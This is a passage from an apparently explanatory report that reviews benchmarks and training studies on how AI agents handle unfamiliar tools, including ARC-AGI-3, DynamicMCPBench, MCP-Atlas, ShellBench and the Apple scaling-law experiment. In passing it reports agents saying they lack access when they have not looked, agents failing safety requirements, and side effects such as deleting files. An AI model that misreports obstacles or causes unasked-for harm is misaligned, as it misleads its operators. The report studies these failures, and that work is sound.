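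This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. All five models come from one company, and Xu and Wu did not vary how closely a given model follows instructions. The command may also have looked odd enough for a careful model to ask the user about it. In the paper's sample task, the agent was creating a support ticket, but the command belonged to a Reddit server.

Xu and Wu count asking the user as a failure, though some operators would prefer an agent that asks before logging itself back in. Astra's 6% does not measure its ability. This matters for the claim about safety because an assessor who tested Astra only with this message would badly underestimate what it could do with a better one.

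### Tools with no description

An agent with no description of a tool has to learn what it does by trying it. The Berkeley tasks with deleted documentation, described earlier, test this. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small visual games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test. The agent can see which actions are available, but nobody tells it what they do, what the rules are or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games also avoid language and outside knowledge, so an agent can't guess what a control does from its name.

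The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent gets full credit for a level if it needs no more actions than the human baseline, partial credit if it needs more, and none if it doesn't finish (*VISTA*, 2026). A score of 50% therefore does not mean that the agent finished half the levels.

In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Some smaller models released that autumn still scored low, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

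Part of the rise comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. The table of results doesn't show which harness each model used, so its scores are not all comparable. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the second kind of harness.

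OpenAI had found the same effect in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They had changed only the history *h* in the earlier formula. An agent that learns a tool by trying it has to remember what it tried, so a tester who gives it a poor memory will underestimate its ability.

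Some of the early difficulty was also visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the games into text as closely as possible, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level without being told the rules. The text versions did not match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles are spatial.

GPT-6 Astra's notes partly show how it learns the controls. In one game, it recorded `rotate=(49,18)`, meaning that clicking at that position turned part of a mechanism. It wrote the rules it had worked out in a compact notation and used them to plan several moves ahead. In a separate test, with a harness that also let it run code, it wrote programs to predict how guards would move through a maze and compared the predictions with what happened. With that harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

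These results are strong evidence that the best agents can learn an unfamiliar set of controls without a description. They are much weaker evidence on whether broad knowledge helps, because the designers tried to make such knowledge useless. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed goals and are deterministic. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one trial can teach the agent a rule. With a real tool, conditions such as wind may change between trials.

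### What a trial costs

Experimenting with an undescribed tool can do more harm than losing a few points in a game. Suppose the greenhouse agent has `tool_7f3a`, with three unnamed inputs and no description. It might soon learn from error messages that the first input must be a zone and the others whole numbers. If it can also read a vent sensor, it could work out which number is the angle. But it might never learn about the wind limit if it only experiments on calm days. And if it opens the seedling vents on a frosty night, the tool will report success even though the cold will kill the plants by morning.

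If each trial has a probability *p* of causing permanent harm, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials safely is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each trial carries a 2% risk of harm, an agent has only a 36% chance of completing 50 trials without harm. Learning from fewer actions therefore makes an agent safer as well as cheaper to run. But the agent usually doesn't know the risk per trial, since a tool's risks are among the things it would have learned from the missing description.

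An operator can reduce the risk by letting the agent practise on a simulator or a copy of the system, or by allowing only calls that read data until it understands the tool. Neither is always possible. Guo and colleagues list safety and privacy among the reasons developers sometimes can't collect trial runs. If a developer has time to write only one sentence about a tool, it should probably say which actions can't be undone, because an agent can't safely find that out by trying.

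## Scoring agents on real tools

Most real jobs need several tools, so an agent can understand every tool's description and still fail. It can also succeed by using tools it already knew. Scores on real tools are therefore good evidence of what agents can do in practice, but weaker evidence of how they handle unfamiliar tools.

### What to measure

Suppose the grower asks an agent to close the orchid vents, heat that zone to 18 degrees and email the new temperature. A tester can check six things:

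| Measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Choice of tool | The agent turns on the lamps to warm the orchids |
| Inputs | It sets the heating to 81 degrees |
| Order of calls | It emails the temperature before the zone has warmed up |
| Final state | A vent jams open, and the agent never notices |
| Unwanted changes | It also switches off the frost alarm |
| Consistency | It does the job correctly on Monday and not on Tuesday |

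*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's choice of tools, the inputs it gives them and the order in which it calls them separately from its final answer. This helps show what went wrong, because a mistake in any of the three can produce a wrong answer. A right answer can also mislead, since a model sometimes knows it already and would have given it even after calling the wrong tool.

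Comparing an agent's calls with a fixed list can instead reject an agent that does the job well. For example, an agent that checks the temperature before closing the vents would fail a strict comparison. The grower mostly cares about the final state and any unwanted changes. To check those, a tester needs a copy of the system to inspect after each run.

### Consistency and pass^k

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of *k* separate attempts. If the agent has a probability *p* of completing a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing all *k* is *pᵏ*. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time,

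0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

so it completes all three attempts only 51% of the time. Many benchmarks report pass@k instead, the share of tasks completed at least once. For the same agent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%. A reader who sees a high score should check which of these it is.

Over a set of *N* tasks with different probabilities *pᵢ*, the expected score is an average:

pass^k = (1/*N*) Σ *pᵢᵏ*

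Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in pass^3, the chance of completing a task on all three attempts. An agent that always completes 80 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20 has a pass^3 of 80%. If it instead had an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^3 would be about 51%.

Real agents pass some tasks every time, fail others every time, and vary on the rest. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 everyday tasks, three times each at every setting. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed about 24% of them all three times and 95% at least once. It actually passed 48.8% all three times and 75.1% at least once, so it never passed about a quarter of the tasks and passed another quarter only some of the time. An operator who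 knows which tasks are in each group can rely on the agent for some jobs and keep it away from others.

### How DynamicMCPBench scores effects

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicMCPBench*, published in July, tried to score what an agent accomplishes without requiring a particular list of calls. They generated and scored the tasks as follows:

1. A language model reads the tools on a set of real MCP servers and writes goals that a user might have.
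2. An agent pursues each goal on the live servers, and the software records the runs that succeed.
3. Another model turns each successful run into checkpoints, the effects that a correct solution has to produce. A checkpoint may require a call to any one of several interchangeable tools, or it may require a certain value to appear in a tool's result.
4. The model can add "minefields", which are effects that must not happen, such as overwriting the wrong record. It also specifies the order of two effects when one depends on the other.
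5. The software scores the original run against its own checkpoints and discards the task if the run fails. This removes about a quarter of the tasks.
6. The tested agent gets the goal, the tools it needs and some distractors. It works on a recording of the servers and passes if it reaches every checkpoint in a permitted order without hitting a minefield.

In the greenhouse example, the checkpoints would be closed orchid vents, heating at 18 degrees and a sent email. Turning off the frost alarm could be a minefield. Nobody grades the agent's written answer.

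Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks from 121 servers, with 50 tasks in each of 15 categories. A task counted only if the agent completed it three times out of three. Scores ranged from 7% to 51%. These are some of them:

| Model | pass^3 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 25.7% |
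| SmolLM3-3B | 7.2% |

Thirty-one percent of the tasks were not solved by any model, and 2% were solved by all of them. The average score was 39% on tasks that needed a chain of one or two tools, 23% on those that needed three or four, and 13% on those that needed five or more.

The 51% is not the limit of current AI, because the only Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test were small and fairly old, and it included no Google Gemini models.

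Long chains of calls would lower the scores even if an agent understood every tool. An agent that makes each call correctly 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a five-call task 77% of the time and succeeds on all three attempts only 46% of the time. Unfamiliar tools may have contributed to the fall from 39% to 13%, but it could have happened without them.

### How far to trust the 51%

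The grader is strict, and some of the failures it records are grading errors. Annotators reviewed all 750 results for one of the best models. They agreed with about 95% of the passes but with only 74% of the results overall, which implies that they disputed roughly half of the failures. The paper's summary cites an agreement of 0.76 as evidence that the scoring is reliable. That figure measures the annotators' agreement with each other about the grader, corrected for chance, so it does not contradict the 74%.

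There are several reasons why a good run might fail:

- The recording contains only the calls that the original agent made. An agent that finds a new route gets an error instead of a result.
- The list of interchangeable tools may leave out one that would have worked.
- An agent that asks a sensible question about an unclear request can fail for asking.
- Some tasks refer to a file or database table that no longer exists when the test runs.

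Kamiński and colleagues also found 104 tasks whose original run did not meet its own checkpoints, despite the earlier check. The share of tasks that no model solved was about four times as high among these as among the rest. Leaving these 104 tasks out raised every model's score by about six points without changing the ranking.

The test is too easy in one respect, because the agent never has to search for the tools it needs. When agents had to find them in a catalogue of 1,168 tools, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points.

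Recordings have drawbacks, but with live servers the scores would have depended on the date of the test. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated 246 of the successful runs on the live servers, only 33% of the completed calls gave the same result. Nearly all the others still worked but returned different data.

### The latest scores

The MCP-Atlas benchmark has 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers, and most tasks need tools from more than one server. When *MCP-Atlas* (2026) came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 62.3% of the tasks. By October 2026, Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, had reported pass rates of 88.1% for Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error are about two points, so these three models are practically tied.

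Some of the rise in scores since the first results comes from changes to the test. In April 2026, Scale Labs changed the judge, allowed agents to make more calls, and retried calls that had failed for temporary reasons. Claude Opus 4.5's score went from 62.3% to 69.8% with no change to the model.

MCP-Atlas splits the correct answer into separate claims, and a model passes if its answer earns at least 75% of the credit, so it can pass with part of the answer missing. The score also doesn't penalize unwanted changes, so an agent that answered correctly but deleted a file in the process would still pass.

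Other tests are harder for the leading models:

| Test | What it scores | Best results | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Answers that earn at least 75% of the credit | Muse Spark 1.1: 88.1%; Claude Fable 5.1: 87.2% | October 2026 |
| HiL-Bench | Noticing missing information and asking for it | Muse Wonder 1.0: 79.7%; Muse Spark 1.3: 66.9%; GPT-6 Astra: 65.3% | October 2026 |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Average share of the requirements met | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% | October 2026 |
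| ShellBench | Tasks with every requirement met | GPT-6 Astra: 62.5%; Claude Fable 5.2: 61.9%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 61.4% | November 2026 |
| A business automation test | Automated business work | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9%; Claude Fable 5.2: 51.4% | November 2026 |

The HiL-Bench scores also come from Scale Labs. The business automation scores come from Anthropic's launch comparison, as reported in Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because meeting 65% of the requirements on average is much easier than meeting every requirement on 65% of tasks.

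Epoch AI, a research group, took its tasks from its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the October scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November tests of those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

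Toolathlon, a benchmark from 2025, uses real Notion and email tools. It leaves out social media and workplace platforms such as Slack because tools tied to accounts and permissions are hard to test.

### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

The tasks in ShellBench come from common themes in more than 10 million requests that people made to AI assistants. A typical request has 43 words and comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports, some of them out of date or contradictory. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses between 7 and 20 November 2026, for a total of 53,100 runs. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety.

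In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that all the guests can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email reveals that it has a private event that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts. Only 152 attempts passed, and 331 failed solely because the agent didn't name the files behind its choice. The instructions included naming the files, so these failures are real, but they have little to do with using tools.

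Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* that 51% of failures involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. An agent can therefore use its tools successfully and still fail the task by leaving out what it found.

Agents failed at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 9.4% of its runs. Of the 26,151 runs that got everything else right, 2,589 failed on safety, so a tester who checked only correctness would have missed them. The failures varied in seriousness. In a task about freight payments, 40% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another task, 79.5% of answers failed because they did not include a plan for a child's school pickup, and this counted as a failure even if the answer never mentioned the pickup. The safety figures therefore partly measure whether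 answers were complete.

GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the 100 tasks and was also one of the models being tested. Human annotators, who did not see its verdicts, agreed with it on 89.9% of the individual requirements they checked. They disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. Since one wrong fail is enough to fail a whole task, the true pass rates may be higher. When the judge graded 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six got both a pass and a fail. Some of the apparent inconsistency of agents may therefore come from the judge, as Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*.

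ShellBench also offers some indirect evidence on how models handle unfamiliar interfaces. Each of its five harnesses has its own tools and instructions, and two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, come from companies whose models were also tested. If models depended heavily on their own company's tools, they should do worse in other harnesses.

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw |
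|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.6% | 53.2% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% |

Claude Fable 5.2 did best in Hermes. OpenAI's two models did about as well in Pi, Hermes and OpenClaw as in Codex, but both scored about ten points lower in Claude Code, where they also made far more calls. This could be because they were unfamiliar with it, but Koc and colleagues point out that changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and software all at once. The models may also have been trained with any of these harnesses.

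### Servers that change

A direct test of unfamiliarity would keep the task the same and change only the tools. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *MCPEvol-Bench*. They first studied how real servers change. Over 12 weeks, the share of remotely hosted servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In a study of the published versions of 515 servers, they found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest version.

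Old versions of servers often no longer run, so the researchers had a language model alter the code of 123 working servers, which had 1,272 tools in total. The model made 11 kinds of changes seen in real servers, such as adding a tool, tightening the limits on an input or rewriting a description. One task was to find morning train tickets from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel list. In the altered version, the ticket tool had a new input for a minimum price and a longer explanation of station codes, and the other tools stayed the same.

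Twelve models attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the altered ones. Each time, they received the current descriptions, which contained the information they needed. Performance on the altered servers still fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Planning errors rose by 34.1% and reasoning errors by 35.6%.

Adding or modifying tools hurt performance the most, while removing unneeded tools or inputs had almost no effect. Adding a tool doesn't make the old ones less familiar, but it gives the agent more to choose from, and each task already offered about 26 tools. The drop in performance therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar tools and longer lists. A tester could separate these effects by adding tools in one version and changing the needed tools in another, with the same number of tools in both.

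Both models are also several generations old. The size of the fall could be quite different for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Separating the causes of failure

When an agent fails a task with a new tool, the tool's novelty is only one possible reason. A tester can check each of the main ones:

| Cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interface | Give the same task with a familiar version of the tool |
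| Long task | Give each step as a separate task |
| Ambiguous instructions | State the request explicitly and try again |
| Missing access | Make the same call by hand with the agent's account |
| Faulty test | Have a person solve the task, then score that solution |

He et al. built the check for ambiguity into their benchmark. They wrote two requests for each set of tool calls, one explicit and one indirect. The explicit request might ask for hotels sorted by review score, and the indirect one for hotels "with good record". The tools and correct calls are the same for both, so any difference in the scores comes from the wording. Models had trouble working out the right tools from the indirect requests.

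Missing access rarely shows up in benchmarks, because researchers set up the accounts in advance. A grower's agent that has no password for the heating system can't control it, however skilled the agent is. But an agent may also report that it lacks access when it hasn't looked. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of problem with 173 tasks on simulated copies of personal apps such as Slack and Instagram. Agents built on models such as GPT-5 often explored the tools too little and missed information that was in the app but not in the request.

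The cause of a failure matters when interpreting MCP-Atlas results. Among the older models that Scale Labs analysed, 36% of failures came from calling no tools at all, the most common cause. Another 25.8% came from stopping partway, and 14.2% from wrong inputs. Of these, only wrong inputs point at all clearly to trouble with a tool's interface, and even they could come from misreading the request. The newest models may fail for different reasons.

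### Which benchmarks test unfamiliar tools

None of these benchmarks shows that a tool was new to the model, and most were not designed to.

| Benchmark | Does it isolate unfamiliarity? | Had the models trained on something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| MCPEvol-Bench | Partly, by altering the servers | The original servers are public, but the altered ones were new |
| DynamicMCPBench | No | Unknown; many of the servers are public |
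| MCP-Atlas | No | Unknown; half of the tasks are public |
| ShellBench | No | Quite possibly |
| TRAJECT-Bench | No, it isolates indirect wording | The leading models had practised calling tools |
| MCP-Persona | No | Unknown; the simulated apps copy popular ones |

ShellBench's tasks were new, but models may have trained on similar ones. Parsewave, which helped build the tasks, has used the same method to make training tasks for leading AI labs. Kamiński and colleagues mention that other researchers have assembled large training sets from real MCP servers, so a model may have already practised with the servers used in a test.

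Scale Labs tries to limit this problem by keeping 500 of the MCP-Atlas tasks private and listing a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Comparing scores on the public and private halves can reveal whether a model has trained on the public tasks, but those tasks are probably easier, so a model may score higher on them without having trained on them. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on the public half and about 66% on the private half. The gap is almost the same for o3-pro (48.8% and about 40%), which OpenAI released in mid-2025, before the tasks were public.

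Even the private tasks use well-known services such as GitHub, Slack and Google Maps. A model could score 88% on MCP-Atlas largely by using services covered in its training data. Benchmark owners could measure how much this affects scores by running the no-description control on some of the tasks.

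## Separating pretraining from training on other tools

Suppose every check indicates that `set_vent` is new to the greenhouse agent, and the agent operates it correctly from its description. The developer also trained the agent on many other tools, which could explain the success, so it is not yet evidence that broad pretraining is responsible, which is part of the safety claim.

### Three explanations

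Pretraining on a lot of code, manuals and ordinary prose may supply the whole skill of using unfamiliar tools. Post-training would then only teach the model how to format a call.

Alternatively, practice with varied tools in post-training may teach a general routine for using new ones, which the pretrained model lacked.

Post-training may instead bring out a skill that the model learned in pretraining. Researchers call this elicitation. In that case, the pretrained model can already use a new tool but seldom does so reliably, and post-training makes the right behaviour more likely.

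These explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | A purely pretrained model | More variety in tool training | A handful of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining supplies the skill | Does well once it knows the format | Helps little | Help only with the format |
| Tool training teaches the skill | Fails, even with many attempts | Helps a lot, and keeps helping | Help little |
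| Tool training brings out the skill | Succeeds on some attempts | Helps up to a limit set by pretraining | Help a lot |

Different explanations may hold for different parts of a task. An agent's knowledge of seedlings almost certainly comes from pretraining, but it could have learned to retry after an error during either pretraining or training on other tools.

### Purely pretrained models

Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, which compares 14 pretrained models with their post-trained versions. A pretrained model only continues text, so they wrote a small program that presents each task as a document. The document lists the tools as Python functions and explains how to write a call, but contains no solved tasks. The program also stops the model when it starts inventing a tool's reply.

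For eight of the pairs, they published results on three tests. The BFCL tasks come from one category of BFCL's multi-turn tests, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ACEBench is another collection of tool-calling tasks. "Within 32" means that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

| Models and test | Pretrained, first attempt | Pretrained, within 32 | Post-trained, first attempt | Post-trained, within 32 |
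|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B, BFCL | 32.8% | 86.5% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Average of eight, BFCL | 15.6% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |
| Average of eight, WebShop | 9.7% | 49.2% | 27.2% | 51.8% |
| Average of eight, ACEBench | 42.6% | 87.7% | 76.2% | 87.4% |

Without the small program, gemma-4-31B and five of the other pretrained models scored zero on BFCL. Their weights were the same with and without the program, so the zeros came from the format rather than a lack of skill.

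The results mostly fit the view that post-training elicits abilities the models already have from pretraining. Post-training nearly tripled first-attempt success on BFCL and WebShop, but the pretrained models almost caught up on two of the three tests when they had 32 attempts. On the third, BFCL, they stayed about 13 points behind on average, so post-training may have added some ability there.

Success within 32 attempts is a generous measure, though, since a 2% chance on each attempt gives a 48% chance of at least one success. WebShop allows only two kinds of action, searching and clicking, so a model can sometimes make the right purchase by chance. Somebody also has to recognise the successful attempt, and when the tool controls a real actuator, the failed attempts have effects too.

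Post-training also made some tasks harder for the model. Over 128 attempts per task on WebShop, the share of tasks that gemma-4-31B completed every time rose from zero to 26.0%, but the share it never completed rose from 12.4% to 44.0%. Oh and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they ran the training themselves. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's first-attempt success from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered its success within 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%. When they made the model vary its answers more on puzzles it kept failing, its first-attempt success was 61.1% and its success within 128 attempts was 69.7%, so training can avoid part of the loss.

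The study has two weaknesses as a test of the safety claim. First, its tools may not have been new to the models, whose developers have not disclosed their training data. Second, two of the pretrained models, both from the Qwen3.5 family, wrote usable tool calls even without the small program. Their pretraining text probably included examples of tool calls, so a "purely pretrained" model may already have seen tool use.

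Even so, the results matter for a developer who hopes to limit an agent by not training it to use tools, because an outsider with the weights of gemma-4-31B could write a similar program and have the model complete about a third of these tasks on the first attempt.

An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *TAPS* (2025) tested how well models turn requests into tool calls and found that general instruction tuning gave modest gains. Llama-2-Chat did worse than its pretrained version, although the researchers had not adapted the prompts to each model.

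### Training 849 models on invented apps

The largest experiment on tool variety comes from Apple. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 imitation apps for shopping, music, finance, messaging and four other categories. Each app has a database and functions that read or change it. The median app has 144 functions, and together they have 10,472. The researchers produced the training data in five steps:

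1. Gemini wrote an instruction, such as buying a red mug, and a program to check the result.
2. It filled the app's database with the records the task needed and some distractors.
3. It wrote a solution. The software discarded the task if the check passed before the solution ran or failed afterwards.
4. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted the task up to four times, and the researchers kept its first success.
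5. Smaller Qwen3.5 models learned to imitate GLM-5.2's reasoning and calls.

This gave 458,752 tasks, and the researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of them. The agent isn't given the tool descriptions at the start, so it has to list the apps, list the tools in an app and read a tool's documentation before calling it. During training, it therefore practises the same steps that an unfamiliar tool requires.

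The table shows success rates before and after training on the full collection. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps with 457 functions, and ASTRA-Bench tests personal-assistant tasks in six apps. The training included neither benchmark and none of the four held-out apps.

| Test | 4B model | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder test | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
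| Held-out synthetic apps | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |

After training, the 4B model did better on AppWorld than the 27B model did before training. This is strong evidence that pretraining doesn't supply the whole skill, at least in small models.

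Some of the gain may have come from learning the test's interface. Every test used the same prompt and look-up functions as the training, and the starting models had not seen them before. On the held-out apps, an agent that finishes the job but doesn't call `complete_task` fails. The starting models could evidently use the interface to some extent, since the 4B model scored 57.4% on ASTRA-Bench through it. But a score of 0.3% on the held-out apps could have several causes besides trouble with new tools.

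The held-out apps also resemble the training apps more than independently written software would, because the same model wrote both from the same instructions. The test has only 100 tasks. AppWorld is better evidence of transfer because other researchers built it, though the training copied its method of having agents act through short blocks of Python.

### Why variety matters more as data grows

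Szot and colleagues also asked whether a fixed number of training tasks should be divided among a few apps or many. For the 9B model, eight apps worked best with 64 to 512 tasks in total, and 64 apps were clearly best with 4,096 or more.

They summarised all the runs in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from its training data:

*P* = σ(*c*₀ + *c*ₐ log₂(*A* × *S* × *D*)) × σ(*b*₀ + *b*ₜ log₂ *T*)^ν

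Here *A* is the number of apps, *S* the number of different starting databases per instruction, *D* the amount of data in each database, and *T* the number of instructions per app. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score *P* averages the results on AppWorld and the held-out apps, on a scale where 0 is the starting model's result and 1 is the best result of any trained model. The researchers fitted the other five numbers separately for each model size.

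The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with the variety of the data. The second shows how close the model gets to that ceiling, and it depends on how much practice the model has with each app. The fitted numbers for the 9B model are *c*₀ = −0.25, *c*ₐ = 0.236, *b*₀ = −0.41, *b*ₜ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46. With *S* = 1 and *D* = 2, they give:

| Total tasks | Apps × tasks per app | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Predicted score |
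|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 64 × 8 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 8,192 | 8 × 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 8,192 | 64 × 128 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

With 512 tasks spread over 64 apps, the model gets too little practice with any of them. With 8,192 tasks in eight apps, further tasks in the same apps improve its performance very little, although even 1,024 tasks per app use only about half of a typical app's tools.

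To test the formula, the researchers fitted it without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, then predicted those runs. The average error was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula that counted only the number of tasks. They found a similar pattern in another collection, SimSAT. With up to 512 tasks, the widest choice of apps generally did worse, but with 1,024 tasks, 32 apps did better than 16.

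The law doesn't distinguish variety of tools from amount of data, because it multiplies *A*, *S* and *D* together and so predicts the same gain from doubling the number of apps as from doubling the data in each database. Only the direct comparison of eight apps with 64 isolates the effect of variety. The fitted values also change erratically with model size (ν is 20 for the 2B model and 0.05 for the 27B model), so they probably don't describe anything fundamental. Nobody knows whether the ceiling would keep rising beyond 64 apps or outside the eight categories.

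Variety in training data seems to matter less for larger models. With 32,768 tasks, a more varied mixture improved the AppWorld score over a repetitive one by 6.6 points for the 4B model, 3.2 for the 9B model and 0.3 for the 27B model. The varied mixture also had more databases and distractors, so the gains can't be credited to the extra apps alone. If the trend continues, a leading model may gain little from training on another thousand ordinary apps.

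Small models can also remain weak after a lot of tool training. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained Qwen3 models in other synthetic environments and raised the 4B model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 33.5% to 48.5%. On MCP-Atlas, which uses real servers, the 8B model's score rose from 5.15% to 13.75%, still far below those of the leading models. This suggests that tool training can't replace everything else a larger model has learned, though the leading models have also had more tool training.

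### What the starting models had already learned

The 4B and 9B models that the Apple experiment started from had very probably been through Qwen's general post-training, not just pretraining. Oh and colleagues list "Qwen3.5-4B" and "Qwen3.5-9B" as the names of post-trained models, while the pretrained versions have "-Base" in their names. Qwen has not fully disclosed its post-training recipe.

Post-training had already taught the 4B model a good deal about calling tools, or brought out an ability it already had. In tests by Oh and colleagues, the post-trained model completed 58.9% of the BFCL tasks at the first attempt, compared with 25.9% for the pretrained version in the same format. The rise from 14.7% to 66.4% on AppWorld thus measures the effect of further tool training on a model that had already had some, and it can't show whether the further training taught a new skill or brought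 out an existing one.

InfTool seems to avoid this problem by starting from a pretrained model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Close the Loop*, report that it raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on BFCL from 19.8% to 70.9%. They made 3,059 tools from 17,713 public services by merging or clarifying them. Language models then played the user, the agent and the tool's server to produce practice conversations. Training the model to imitate good conversations raised its score to 65.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.9%.

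In the same paper, Qwen's own post-trained version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scores 62.2%. InfTool's gain is therefore about 9 points over ordinary post-training, compared with 51 over the pretrained model. The pretrained model's 19.8% may also be a poor measure of its skill, since such a model can fail just because it doesn't know the format.

InfTool's results are more impressive on τ²-Bench, a customer-service simulation that was not part of the training. Success rates rose from the Instruct version's 40.0% to 67.0% on retail tasks, from 26.0% to 60.0% on airline tasks and from 21.0% to 67.5% on telecom tasks. Some of what the model learned evidently carried over, though it may have been how to manage a long conversation as much as how to read a new tool's description.

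The quality of the tool definitions mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained on the original definitions without merging or clarifying them, the model scored 55.2%, below Qwen's own version. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that repairing faulty environments and checking programs, with the set of training tasks held fixed, added between 3.65 and 5.25 points on three benchmarks. If an experiment adds tools without controlling their quality, researchers could therefore mistake the effect of bad data for the effect of variety.

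### Seen and unseen tools

An average score can hide whether a model remembered a tool or read about a new one. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by testing four combinations of seen and unseen requests with seen and unseen tools. It started from 800 requests that each needed one tool, and used GPT-4o to write weaker versions of the tools and new requests to suit them. The training included cases with no suitable tool, cases with only a weak one, and cases where the model had to choose the better of two.

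The table shows how often each model chose the right tool across all four combinations:

| Model | No further training | Trained on the original examples | Trained with GenTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 29.0% | 31.6% | 86.3% |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3% | 18.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40.5% | 48.1% | 90.2% |

GPT-4o scored 75.9% without such training. But much of GenTool's advantage came from requests the models had seen. It beat a simpler version of the same training by 34.1 points when both the request and the tool were familiar, but by only 2.8 points when both were new. An "unseen" tool could also be the stronger version of one the model had trained on, such as a better calendar, so these results do not show that a model could use a very different kind of tool.

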